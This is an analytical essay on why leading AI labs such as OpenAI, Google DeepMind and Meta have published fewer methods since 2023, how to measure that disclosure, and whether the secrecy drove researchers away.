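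It is hard to tell why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and computing power. These details would have been of little use to scammers but of great interest to competitors, which suggests a commercial motive, as Sutskever more or less admitted. But there is also a safety argument for keeping such information from competitors. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a forum post from around the time of GPT-4, praises DeepMind for attracting less attention to its progress. The post opposes capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, but argues that anyone who insists on doing it should work where it is likely to stay private. It argues that publishing such research would feed an arms race that would probably kill everyone.

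If that argument is right, a lab that keeps its training methods secret for profit also makes the world safer, so one can't tell from the secrecy whether the lab's motive was profit or safety. Hassabis seems partly sympathetic to the argument. He told Albergotti that it might be a good thing if the decline in open research, along with shortages of parts such as memory chips, slowed AI down.

Safety and commercial motives are easier to tell apart when publishing would serve safety but not the company's commercial interests. OpenAI's long account of GPT-4's risks is some evidence that it was motivated by safety, since a purely commercial company would have had little reason to publish so much about its own product's faults. Security researchers often delay a paper about a vulnerability in another company's system until that company has fixed it, but DeepMind reportedly blocked some of these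 papers because of how they would look, which suggests a commercial motive.

Legal risk is another, less prominent reason. Fox Business mentions that a company may face legal claims if its training data includes copyrighted material. This could explain why companies say so little about their data even when they release almost everything else, as Meta did with Llama.

All of these reasons depend on secrecy working. Albergotti reports that people at top labs commonly say it doesn't affect the pace of progress, because researchers change employers so quickly that the work might as well be public. The former Brain researcher used the same point to argue for publishing. But a departing employee usually knows only part of a method, and the new employer still has to rebuild it. When competing labs are months apart, a six-month delay is useful even if the secret always gets out.

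Safety may since have become a stronger reason, as Sutskever predicted. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. But their fears are about OpenAI and Anthropic releasing models, and don't explain why other companies began restricting papers as early as February 2023.

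### DeepSeek and other labs that kept publishing

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a leading lab doesn't have to hide its methods. In May 2024 it released its V2 language model with a paper explaining how it worked. A new design, multi-head latent attention, cut one of the main uses of memory to 5–13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon cut their own prices.

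DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained its policy that July in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked whether competitors would quickly copy the new design, Liang said that secrecy would protect DeepSeek only temporarily, and that its real advantage was a team that kept learning and could innovate again. Publishing papers and open-sourcing models, he said, "do not cost us anything". He added that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that openness earns the company respect and makes it more attractive.

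In terms of the earlier condition, Liang was claiming that L, the cost of leakage, was zero and that both the savings on pay and the other gains were positive. L can't have been exactly zero, because Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had already applied V2's training setup to his own models. But it was probably close to zero, because DeepSeek, unusually, had little business to lose. A hedge fund that Liang also ran paid for its research, it wasn't looking for investors, and it had no consumer products. It sold access to its models at a small profit and hoped other companies would build businesses on them.

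Liang's account of recruitment is plausible given whom DeepSeek hired. Most of the people behind V2 were recent graduates or PhD students near the end of their studies, who had the most to gain from becoming known. The new attention design began as one young researcher's idea, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. After publication, an American analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark credited DeepSeek with hiring "unfathomable geniuses". The inventors couldn't have received that kind of praise for a secret design. Still, Liang was speaking as an employer, and the interview doesn't show what DeepSeek would have had to pay if it had kept the work secret.

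When the interviewer said that DeepSeek resembled OpenAI in its early days and asked whether it would close too, Liang said it would not. OpenAI's founders had also praised openness while they were small and needed people, although they privately expected to reverse it. Liang's promise became harder to keep after January 2025, when DeepSeek's free chat app became popular around the world and gave the company a business that competitors could take. DeepSeek nevertheless kept publishing its methods, including how it trained R1, the model behind that success. In January 2026, its researchers released *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper with code on a new way for language models to store and retrieve knowledge.

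Smaller companies have published selectively. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how several firms that sell AI to businesses chose what to publish. Cohere, a Toronto startup, has a research arm of about 30 people that released Aya, a model for 101 languages, along with its training data. Thousands of independent researchers helped build Aya, and what Cohere learned from the project improved its commercial model in Arabic, Korean and other languages. But Cohere withheld the private data behind its commercial models and some improvements to their performance, for business and safety reasons.

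ServiceNow, a business software company with a 55-person research group, was less likely to publish work that was then going into its products. When it did publish such work, it replaced its private data with public data before releasing the paper, and it sometimes applied for intellectual property protection first. Replacing the data is an easy way to reduce leakage, because researchers can still publish their method while competitors don't get the data that makes it work best for ServiceNow's customers. It also used its research group to convince potential recruits and customers that it was serious about AI.

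Richard Socher, who ran the AI assistant company You.com, thought publishing made sense for a startup only once it was earning a profit. DeepSeek could publish early because it didn't depend on investors, but a startup that has to raise money may need to show that it owns something others can't copy.

The models discussed here differ a good deal in what their developers released:

| Model | Weights | Design and size | Training data |
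|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Small version first, full model nine months later | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | No | No | No |
| Llama (Meta, from 2023) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V2 (2024) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aya (Cohere, 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even DeepSeek did not release its training data. A competitor could copy DeepSeek's design but would have to collect its own text, which gives DeepSeek some of the protection that ServiceNow gets by using public data in the work it publishes.

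### Results and safety findings

A lab can publish many results while hiding its methods. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, all from a model it hadn't released. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof. Mathematicians can therefore confirm and use these results without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

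Fox Business found 161 papers in OpenAI's research archive in spring 2023, going back to 2016. OpenAI thus posted more than four times as many manuscripts in one day as it had listed from its first seven years. Those manuscripts contain nothing that would help a competitor train the model, so the increase in OpenAI's paper count since GPT-4 does not show that the company became more open.

Papers like these also do little for recruitment. They advertise the lab and may attract people who want to work with its models, but they don't show an outside employer what any particular OpenAI researcher contributed. A model found the proofs, and the researchers' own achievement, training that model, remains secret.

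Safety findings are harder to separate from methods. OpenAI said in 2018 that it expected to share more of them as it published less of its other research. Outside evaluators now produce some of these findings by testing companies' models. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings could expose trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since an evaluator may have to describe how a company trains or monitors a model to explain why it misbehaves. But it also gives the companies a commercial reason to hold back research that both say the world needs.

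## How much less do AI companies publish now?

Companies posted about three and a half times as many AI preprints in 2025 as in 2021, and their share of the field's preprints hardly changed. But over the same years, the leading labs stopped disclosing basic facts about their main models.

### Industry's share of AI preprints

The broadest count comes from Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected the papers posted between 2021 and 2025 to the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry or mixed, based on its authors' affiliations. If the affiliations were unclear, the model also used email addresses, so an author with a google.com address counted as industry. In a test on 100 papers, 93% of the labels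 were right. The percentages below are calculated from the yearly counts.

| Year | All papers | Company authors only | Company and academic authors | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 729 (5.8%) | 2,528 (20.2%) | 32% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 822 (5.6%) | 3,186 (21.5%) | 30% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 1,219 (5.6%) | 4,623 (21.2%) | 28% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 1,902 (5.8%) | 6,412 (19.4%) | 29% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 2,594 (5.8%) | 7,441 (16.6%) | 37% |

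The share of papers written only by company researchers stayed between 5.6% and 5.8%. OpenAI and Google both became more secretive in early 2023, but this had no visible effect on that share.

About a third of the papers had no clear affiliation, which is a lot when company-only papers are just 6% of the total. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these unknown papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest were similar. This raises the company-only share to between 7% and 10%, again without a clear trend. The adjusted number of company-only papers appears to double between 2023 and 2024, but much of that increase comes from the small samples, which contained three company-only papers for 2023 and seven for 2024.

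The fall in joint papers in 2025 is probably not real either. The December data were incomplete, with only 12 joint papers among more than 3,000, and many of the unknown papers that year turned out to be joint work. After the adjustment, joint papers were about 28% of the 2025 total, the highest share of the five years. So there is no sign that companies in general stopped their researchers from writing papers with academics.

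These figures cover all companies, from Google to small consultancies, and the labs known to have restricted publication wrote only some of the papers. If one lab wrote a tenth of all company-only papers and then halved its output, industry's share would fall from 5.8% to 5.5%. The share already varied by about that much, and papers from a few new companies could easily make up the difference. Companies were also investing far more in AI by 2025, so their share might have risen if publication rules had stayed the same.

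The average company-only paper also has more authors, up from 4.6 in 2021 to 7.7 in 2025. Companies wrote three and a half times as many papers in 2025, which would have taken about six times as many researchers if each had appeared on the same number of papers in both years. Training a large model takes many people, so larger teams aren't evidence of secrecy. But each researcher gets less of the credit for a typical paper, which matters to anyone who publishes to build a record.

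### Counts for individual labs

Counting a lab's papers is hard because databases can miss them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They started with OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly papers, but found nothing from Anthropic there. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, which OpenAlex doesn't cover.

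Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by adding papers and research blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do the same for Meta, so its total is probably too low. They also divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced the five companies' combined total from 2,157 to 1,527, of which OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62.

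OpenAI's research archive listed 161 papers by spring 2023, two and a half times as many as Strauss and colleagues credited to it in a count two years later. The archive's figure is higher because it went back to 2016, wasn't limited to generative AI and gave OpenAI full credit for joint work, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI's output collapsed.

The number of papers a lab publishes is also a poor measure of their influence. The companies' papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone received 58% of the five companies' citations. If it withheld only a few of its most useful papers, other researchers would lose a lot, but its paper count would barely change.

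The *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project that collects data on AI, covers hundreds of companies. For Google's parent company, ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)* reports 9,420 AI articles between 2013 and 2023, including 4,194 at top AI conferences. Totals over so many years are almost useless for detecting a recent change. If a lab published 1,000 papers a year for nine years and 500 in the tenth, its ten-year total would be only 5% lower than if it had kept publishing at the same rate. The same page reports that Alphabet's AI research grew by an average of 20.8% a year, but that figure covers 2018 to 2021, before the restrictions.

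None of these sources gives yearly counts of conference papers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the rules changed, so they can't show whether any of the four published less.

Ioannidis and colleagues used a stricter counting rule in a July 2026 preprint on 317 AI startups valued at over $1 billion. They credited a startup with a paper only if one of its researchers was the first or last author, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the head of the group. This avoids crediting a company for a minor contribution to a university project, but it also misses papers on which company researchers did substantial work as middle authors. The study excludes Google and Meta, which are not startups, and doesn't count blog posts or technical reports. It is better suited to measuring how much startups publish than how much that has changed,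 and it doesn't show what happened at the labs that had recruited most openly on the promise of publication.

Even accurate yearly counts could mislead, because reorganisations shift papers from one lab's count to another's. When Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the combined lab gained hundreds of researchers who had previously published under another name. Its count could have risen that year even if every researcher in it had published less.

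Embargoes cause a different problem, because they reduce the number of papers published only temporarily. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and starts delaying each one by six months on 1 January. It releases no new papers until July and then ten a month again, so its yearly total falls from 120 to 60 and returns to 120 the year after. Anyone looking only at the totals would think the restriction had ended, although every paper was still coming out six months late. DeepMind's reported embargo applied only to some papers, so its effect on the count would have been smaller and even harder to notice.

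### What companies disclose about their models

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that several of the models that took the most computing power to train no longer come with a parameter count (the usual measure of a model's size), the amount of training data or the length of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that withhold these facts. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. This doesn't show that models have stopped growing, because the labs that build the most capable models no longer report their counts, and independent estimates of the computing power used in training continue to rise.

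Training code has become scarcer too. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, 80 had unreleased training code and only 4 had fully open code. In 2020, the numbers with open and unreleased code were about equal. Some of this change is probably due to companies building a larger share of the models. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95, and universities alone produced one. If companies were always less likely than universities to release code, the share of models with open code would have fallen even if no company had changed its policy. The missing parameter counts are better evidence of a change in policy, since OpenAI and Google used to publish them.

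Stanford HAI also looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, which is the nearest thing here to a count of important papers. Industry alone wrote 17 of those from 2021 and 19 of those from 2022, but only 6 of those from 2024. This is what one would expect if companies were holding back their best work while still publishing plenty of other papers, but it doesn't prove that they were, because papers written jointly with universities are in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the top papers of 2024, one more than industry wrote alone, so at least one of Google's must have had authors from outside industry. The list may also change as recent papers collect more citations, but a fall from 19 to 6 is too large to dismiss as noise.

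*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Taken at face value, these scores mean that companies became much more open and then lost nearly all the gain within about a year and a half.

But both changes come partly from changes in the method. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. The mix of companies has a limited effect, since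 the 2025 average would still be only about 46 without the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney.

Changes at individual companies avoid the problem of a changing sample, though not that of changing indicators:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Source of 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Company's report |
| Anthropic | −5 | Researchers' own search |
| Google | −6 | Company's report |
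| OpenAI | −14 | Company's report |
| Meta | −29 | Company's report |
| Mistral | −37 | Researchers' own search |

The new indicators could easily explain the small falls in score at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta, whose score halved even though it submitted a report. Of the six companies assessed in all three years, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

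The most convincing cases are companies that stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before, because changes in scoring can't explain them. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the most open companies overall, with a score of 66.

A company can score low and still publish its methods. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although DeepSeek explains in detail how it designs and trains its models. Only 34 of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release, including risks, usage policies and economic effects. These matter to customers and governments, but a researcher choosing between two labs probably cares much more about being able to publish a new training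 method than about whether the employer explains its data retention policy.

### Measuring disclosure properly

A good measure would follow a fixed set of researchers, such as everyone who worked at a given lab in 2021, so that hiring and mergers would not affect the count. The academics who moved to large companies before 2022 were already publishing far less than those who stayed at universities, so a lab that hires more of them can raise its total while its output per person falls. The set should include people who later leave the lab, with their papers counted separately. Otherwise, if the researchers keenest to publish resigned, the drop could be mistaken for the effect of the lab's rules on everyone. The measure would also need a comparison group at universities or at labs that kept their old rules, because many researchers publish less as they become managers.

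The measure should cover every format, including conference papers, preprints, technical reports and research posts on company websites, and count work only once if it appears in several formats. Where possible, it should record both when the authors finished the work and when the company released it, because the gap between the two dates would reveal a permanent delay.

Most importantly, someone has to judge how much of its method each paper discloses. Independent experts could rate how well a competent team could rebuild something important from the text. The GPT-4 report would score poorly despite its length. The table below uses an invented lab to show why this matters, with each paper rated from 0 to 10 for usefulness to a competitor.

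| Kind of paper | Rating of each paper | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the main model | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Other new methods | 3 | 30 | 28 |
| Tests of existing models | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Results that a model produced | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| **Total papers** | | **100** | **150** |
| **Total disclosure** | | **330** | **144** |

Total disclosure is the sum of all the papers' ratings. The lab publishes 50% more papers in 2025 but discloses 56% less. The drop is larger for those who work on the main model, who went from 20 papers a year to 2.

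Experts who rate a lab's papers can't see the ones it blocked. One solution is to list what another team would need to rebuild the lab's main model each year (the design, size, data, training procedure and computing power) and count how many of these the lab has published. By this measure, OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3.

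## Have labs that publish less lost researchers?

Google DeepMind is the best case to examine because it recruited academics by promising that they could publish, then restricted publication. Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers, has tracked who joined the lab and who left. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis that Nolan reported. Its share of all such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest regional fall Zeki recorded for any major lab.

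Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research.

### What Zeki measured

Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, machine learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, executives and interns. Anyone who doesn't describe their job publicly is missing, so the totals may be too low. Zeki also has a product to sell, and advertises its records of technical talent as the most accurate ever created (Zeki Data, 2025).

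DeepMind's hiring in the region probably fell much less than its share of hiring did. By Zeki's figures, research and engineering hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If the region grew at that pace, companies there hired about 186 people for every 100 they had hired three years earlier, and DeepMind's hires fell from 49 of the 100 to about 35 of the 186. That is a drop of 29%, while its share fell by 62%. The rest of the fall in share comes from other companies, mainly Anthropic and Mistral, expanding where DeepMind once had few rivals.

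The ratio of hires to departures is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how fast a lab is growing. If a lab grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction x of its staff leave, it has to hire g + x, so

**hires per departure = (g + x) / x = 1 + g/x**

Suppose 10% of a lab's staff leave every year. The lab makes 11 hires per departure if it doubles in size in a year, but only two if it grows by 10%, even though its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases.

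The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, provides a separate estimate of the share of staff who leave each year. It found that 78% of the people DeepMind hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, which means about 12% left each year. According to Zeki, DeepMind's staff grew by an average of 27% a year. Together, these figures give a ratio of hires to departures of a little over 3. For the ratio to reach 12 at that rate of growth, only 2.5% of staff could have left each year.

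The starting figure of 12 is therefore stranger than the final figure of 2. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, in the quarter when Zeki's comparison begins. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new hires when their public profiles changed, the ratio started artificially high. Or DeepMind may have been hiring unusually fast.

| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in staff (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
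|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | – | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in mid-2026 | 27% | 78% |

The ratio of hires to departures tracks growth much more closely than retention. DeepMind has the lowest ratio of the four but kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic, at least until early 2025. Small differences in the ratio also mean little, because estimates vary between sources. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire data in which Meta hired two engineers for each one who left in the year to August 2025, whereas Zeki's data show three.

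Google denies that it has a retention problem. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered an AI job accept (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Zeki's ratio could have fallen at the same time if DeepMind was hiring more slowly. But Google's figures cover all its AI staff, and the attrition rate gives a Nobel laureate's departure the same weight as anyone else's. The acceptance rate also excludes people who wouldn't apply to a lab that might block their papers.

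Some of the more alarming departure figures look consistent with normal turnover. Zeki reports that 13 of the 29 researchers named on the AlphaFold2 paper, DeepMind's 2021 work on predicting protein shapes, have left the company. With turnover of 12% a year, 13 or 14 of them would have left by now.

### Where the leavers went and what they blamed

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also withhold the methods behind their main models, and Meta had tightened its review of FAIR's papers. Many of those who went to Meta probably didn't join FAIR, because Hurd named Meta's superintelligence group as one of the groups taking DeepMind's share of hires. These destinations suggest that most of the researchers who left DeepMind didn't leave mainly to publish.

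Publication could still have mattered in two ways. First, labs that hide their training methods may differ in what else they let researchers publish, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, did give publishing as a reason. Second, a lab may lose more researchers by breaking a promise than by never making it. People who joined Anthropic knew roughly what they would be able to publish, so those who minded could stay away. DeepMind had spent a decade selecting people who wanted to work somewhere like a university. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then had to build products for Google. If this explanation is right, DeepMind should lose mainly its older staff, and its departures should slow once they have gone.

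Three current and two former employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to cash-heavy offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) relied on three current employees and one former employee, who also mentioned burnout. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Neither group named the publication rules as a cause. Zeki, whose data can show when people left but not why, suggested that explanation.

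The kinds of researchers DeepMind lost fit either explanation. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind was meanwhile gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science. The reported embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, so researchers in that field had the most reason to resent it. They were also the people rivals most wanted to hire. A good test would compare two groups of researchers who had equally attractive outside offers but only one of which was subject to the embargo.

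### Timing and noncompete agreements

Dean told Google's AI staff to hold back papers in February 2023. DeepMind's embargo was in place by the start of April 2025, when The Next Web and others picked up the Financial Times report on it. Nolan gives Zeki's ratio only for the first and last quarters of the period. If it fell steadily, it was already down to about 6 in spring 2025. A sharp drop in the quarterly figures after the embargo began would support Zeki's interpretation.

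In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, Smith (2023) used LinkedIn to count 16 former DeepMind staff who started companies in the year to November 2023, up from 7 the year before. The former employees he quotes complained about the new emphasis on products, uncertainty about whether basic research would survive, and Google's slowness to release anything. None mentioned publication rules. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way. SignalFire expected some of this imbalance because DeepMind has many more people who could leave. It published the report within two months of the news about the embargo, too soon for the embargo to explain much of the imbalance.

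The turn to products and the publication rules are also hard to separate. A company blocks a paper because the work has become valuable, and it directs researchers more closely for the same reason, as Aghion and colleagues predicted. A DeepMind researcher might lose the right to choose a project and the right to publish it within a few months. Stern found that biologists' job offers combined these freedoms, and DeepMind seems to have withdrawn them together.

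DeepMind's contracts make the timing even harder to interpret. A noncompete agreement bars employees from working for a rival for a fixed period after they resign. DeepMind used these agreements to keep some staff, especially those on Gemini, out of rival labs for months, and some senior researchers out for a full year with pay, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from the lab contacted him every week in despair about how to escape, and that they were also asking him for jobs. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively.

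California doesn't enforce these agreements, but British courts can if the terms are reasonable, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Some researchers there considered moving to California to get around them. A person who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might not have appeared at Anthropic until April 2026. If Zeki relied on public profiles to date departures, some of the people it recorded as leaving in 2026 had decided to leave a year earlier.

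Noncompetes and embargoes both delay rivals from using a lab's ideas. The former Brain researcher had argued that there was little point in withholding papers when the people who wrote them could quit and take the ideas with them. A year of paid leave delays that transfer, which makes withholding papers more useful to the lab. A researcher with a paper under embargo may spend that year unable to work for a competitor and finish it with little recent work to show. One former DeepMind employee asked Business Insider who would want to sign somebody who couldn't start for a year.

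Withholding papers can also help a lab keep people, because rivals find it harder to identify good researchers. Wu found this effect at smaller technology companies. It was probably weak at DeepMind, whose best researchers were already famous.

### LeCun, Silver and others who left

Among prominent departures, LeCun's from Meta is the one most often linked to publication rules. The extra review at FAIR bothered him so much that in September 2025 he talked of quitting as its chief scientist, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. When his departure was reported in November, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun reportedly leaving Meta to launch new AI startup* listed the new rules among his frustrations.

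LeCun gave a different main reason for leaving. He had spent years on world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. In WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he said Meta had changed its strategy to catch up on language models, which didn't interest him. He also thought the best customers for world models were industrial companies, which had little to do with Meta's consumer business. In November he told Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". He made a similar point about reaching industries beyond Meta's in his public announcement, according to The Decoder.

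He had other complaints. Meta had put him under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old former head of a data-labelling company, and in October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Earlier that year, former employees had said that FAIR was "dying a slow death" (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). In a Financial Times interview, LeCun called the published test results for Meta's Llama 4 model misleading and objected to anyone telling a researcher like him what to do (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). These complaints are mostly about control over the research. Even if Meta had dropped the extra review, LeCun would still have been working at a company that had bet on a technology he considered a dead end.

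LeCun's new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), promises to publish. Its website says it will work with academics through "open publications and open source", then invites readers to apply for a job. AMI's founders include Michael Rabbat and Pascale Fung, who had held senior research posts at Meta, and Saining Xie, who had worked at Google DeepMind. They may have joined for the science, to work with LeCun or for a founder's stake, so their arrival doesn't show how much the promise to publish mattered to them.

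David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on the Go programs, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Silver wants to build systems that discover knowledge instead of learning it from human writing. According to the interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he left only to pursue a completely new path, in a lab devoted entirely to that approach. He doesn't appear to have complained about publication, and it's unclear whether Ineffable will publish its methods. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, describes him as a professor at University College London, so he also has an academic post, like LeCun.

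Ineffable has attracted other DeepMind veterans. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Wojciech Czarnecki and Lasse Espeholt were among six cofounders added in September 2026. Dean, who had announced Google's 2023 rule on papers, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start a company, Discovery Loop.

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. According to The Decoder, he said that the kind of fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible at a heavily commercialised lab. Like Silver and LeCun, Tworek was talking about what a lab will let its researchers study. Founders are also a poor guide to other researchers, because they can decide what their company publishes but have to find investors, who may prefer that it publish nothing useful to competitors.

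Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from DeepMind in June 2026 over an agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to reconsider the agreement, and Axios's sources said it came up often in exit interviews. Google disputes that people are leaving in large numbers because of the deal. A lab can thus lose people by changing its principles as well as its publication rules, and DeepMind changed both within about a year and a half.

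### What labs offer instead

Closed labs can offer researchers a lot instead of publication, most obviously money. In 2023, recruiters told DeepMind researchers they could easily get $700,000 or $800,000 a year elsewhere. In 2025, Meta hired people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with packages of more than $100 million, according to eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup*. Few people got these packages, and some of Meta's existing researchers resented the difference in pay.

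At Stern's discount of about 20%, someone with a $100 million package would give up $20 million to publish. Few people would do that, even if they said in a survey that they would, so the discount is probably much lower at the top of the market. Even someone willing to do it would need an open employer offering $80 million.

Shares may matter more than salary. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer stock before going public, and employees told Nolan that engineers were hurrying to join such labs, hoping to become very rich. Google can't easily match this, because Alphabet is already so large that its shares are unlikely to multiply in value. Instead, Google gave some DeepMind staff large retention and equity bonuses.

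Computing power also attracts researchers, since many ideas can only be tested on large machines. In the summer of 2026, Google was on track to spend $190 billion that year, according to Axios. *Yann LeCun's raises $1 billion in bet against LLMs* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors. This was Europe's largest first funding round at the time, but it would cover only about two days of Google's spending. Much of Google's money serves customers rather than research, but the gap is still enormous. A researcher who wants to study how the largest language models learn may be unable to do the work at AMI, and so would have no paper to publish there.

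Researchers also want to work on the strongest models. DeepMind's staff complained more about falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic than about limits on publishing. Leads in AI rarely last long, so this explanation for departures can be tested. If fewer researchers leave DeepMind once its models catch up, while its publication rules stay the same, the rules were probably a minor cause.

Anthropic relies partly on its mission. According to OODA Loop, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said employees were staying anyway. Anthropic also refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon asked, which may have impressed people who disliked Google's agreement. Anthropic's shares were also rising in value, so it's hard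 to say how many employees would have stayed for the mission alone.

### When the leading labs close together

LeCun still argues, in his conversation with Manyika, that famously secretive companies struggle to build top AI research groups. That described Apple fairly well, and it began publishing in 2016 to help it hire. The argument is hard to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which became more secretive than the labs of the 2010s and grew faster than any of them. This may be because Apple was closed while its rivals were open, whereas nearly all of today's leading labs are closed.

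The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every leading lab pays a researcher $1 million a year and offers computing power the researcher values at another $300,000. The researcher values the right to publish at $200,000. A small open lab pays $700,000 and has little computing power.

| Situation | Value of the closed job | Best open alternative | What the closed lab must do |
|---|---|---|---|
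| One leading lab closes | $1.3 million | $1.5 million, at another leading lab | Pay $200,000 more |
| All leading labs close | $1.3 million | $900,000, at the small lab | Nothing |

The researcher values publishing equally in both rows but leaves only in the first. Once all the leading labs have restricted publication, only someone who values publishing at more than $600,000, or 60% of their pay, would move to the small lab. That threshold is three times Stern's discount. A lab that restricts publication alone has to compensate its researchers, but when all the leading labs do it, the researcher bears the $200,000 loss without compensation.

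The labs could have restricted publication without coordinating. When one lab publishes less, the next risks losing fewer researchers by doing the same, because those who want to publish have fewer places to go.

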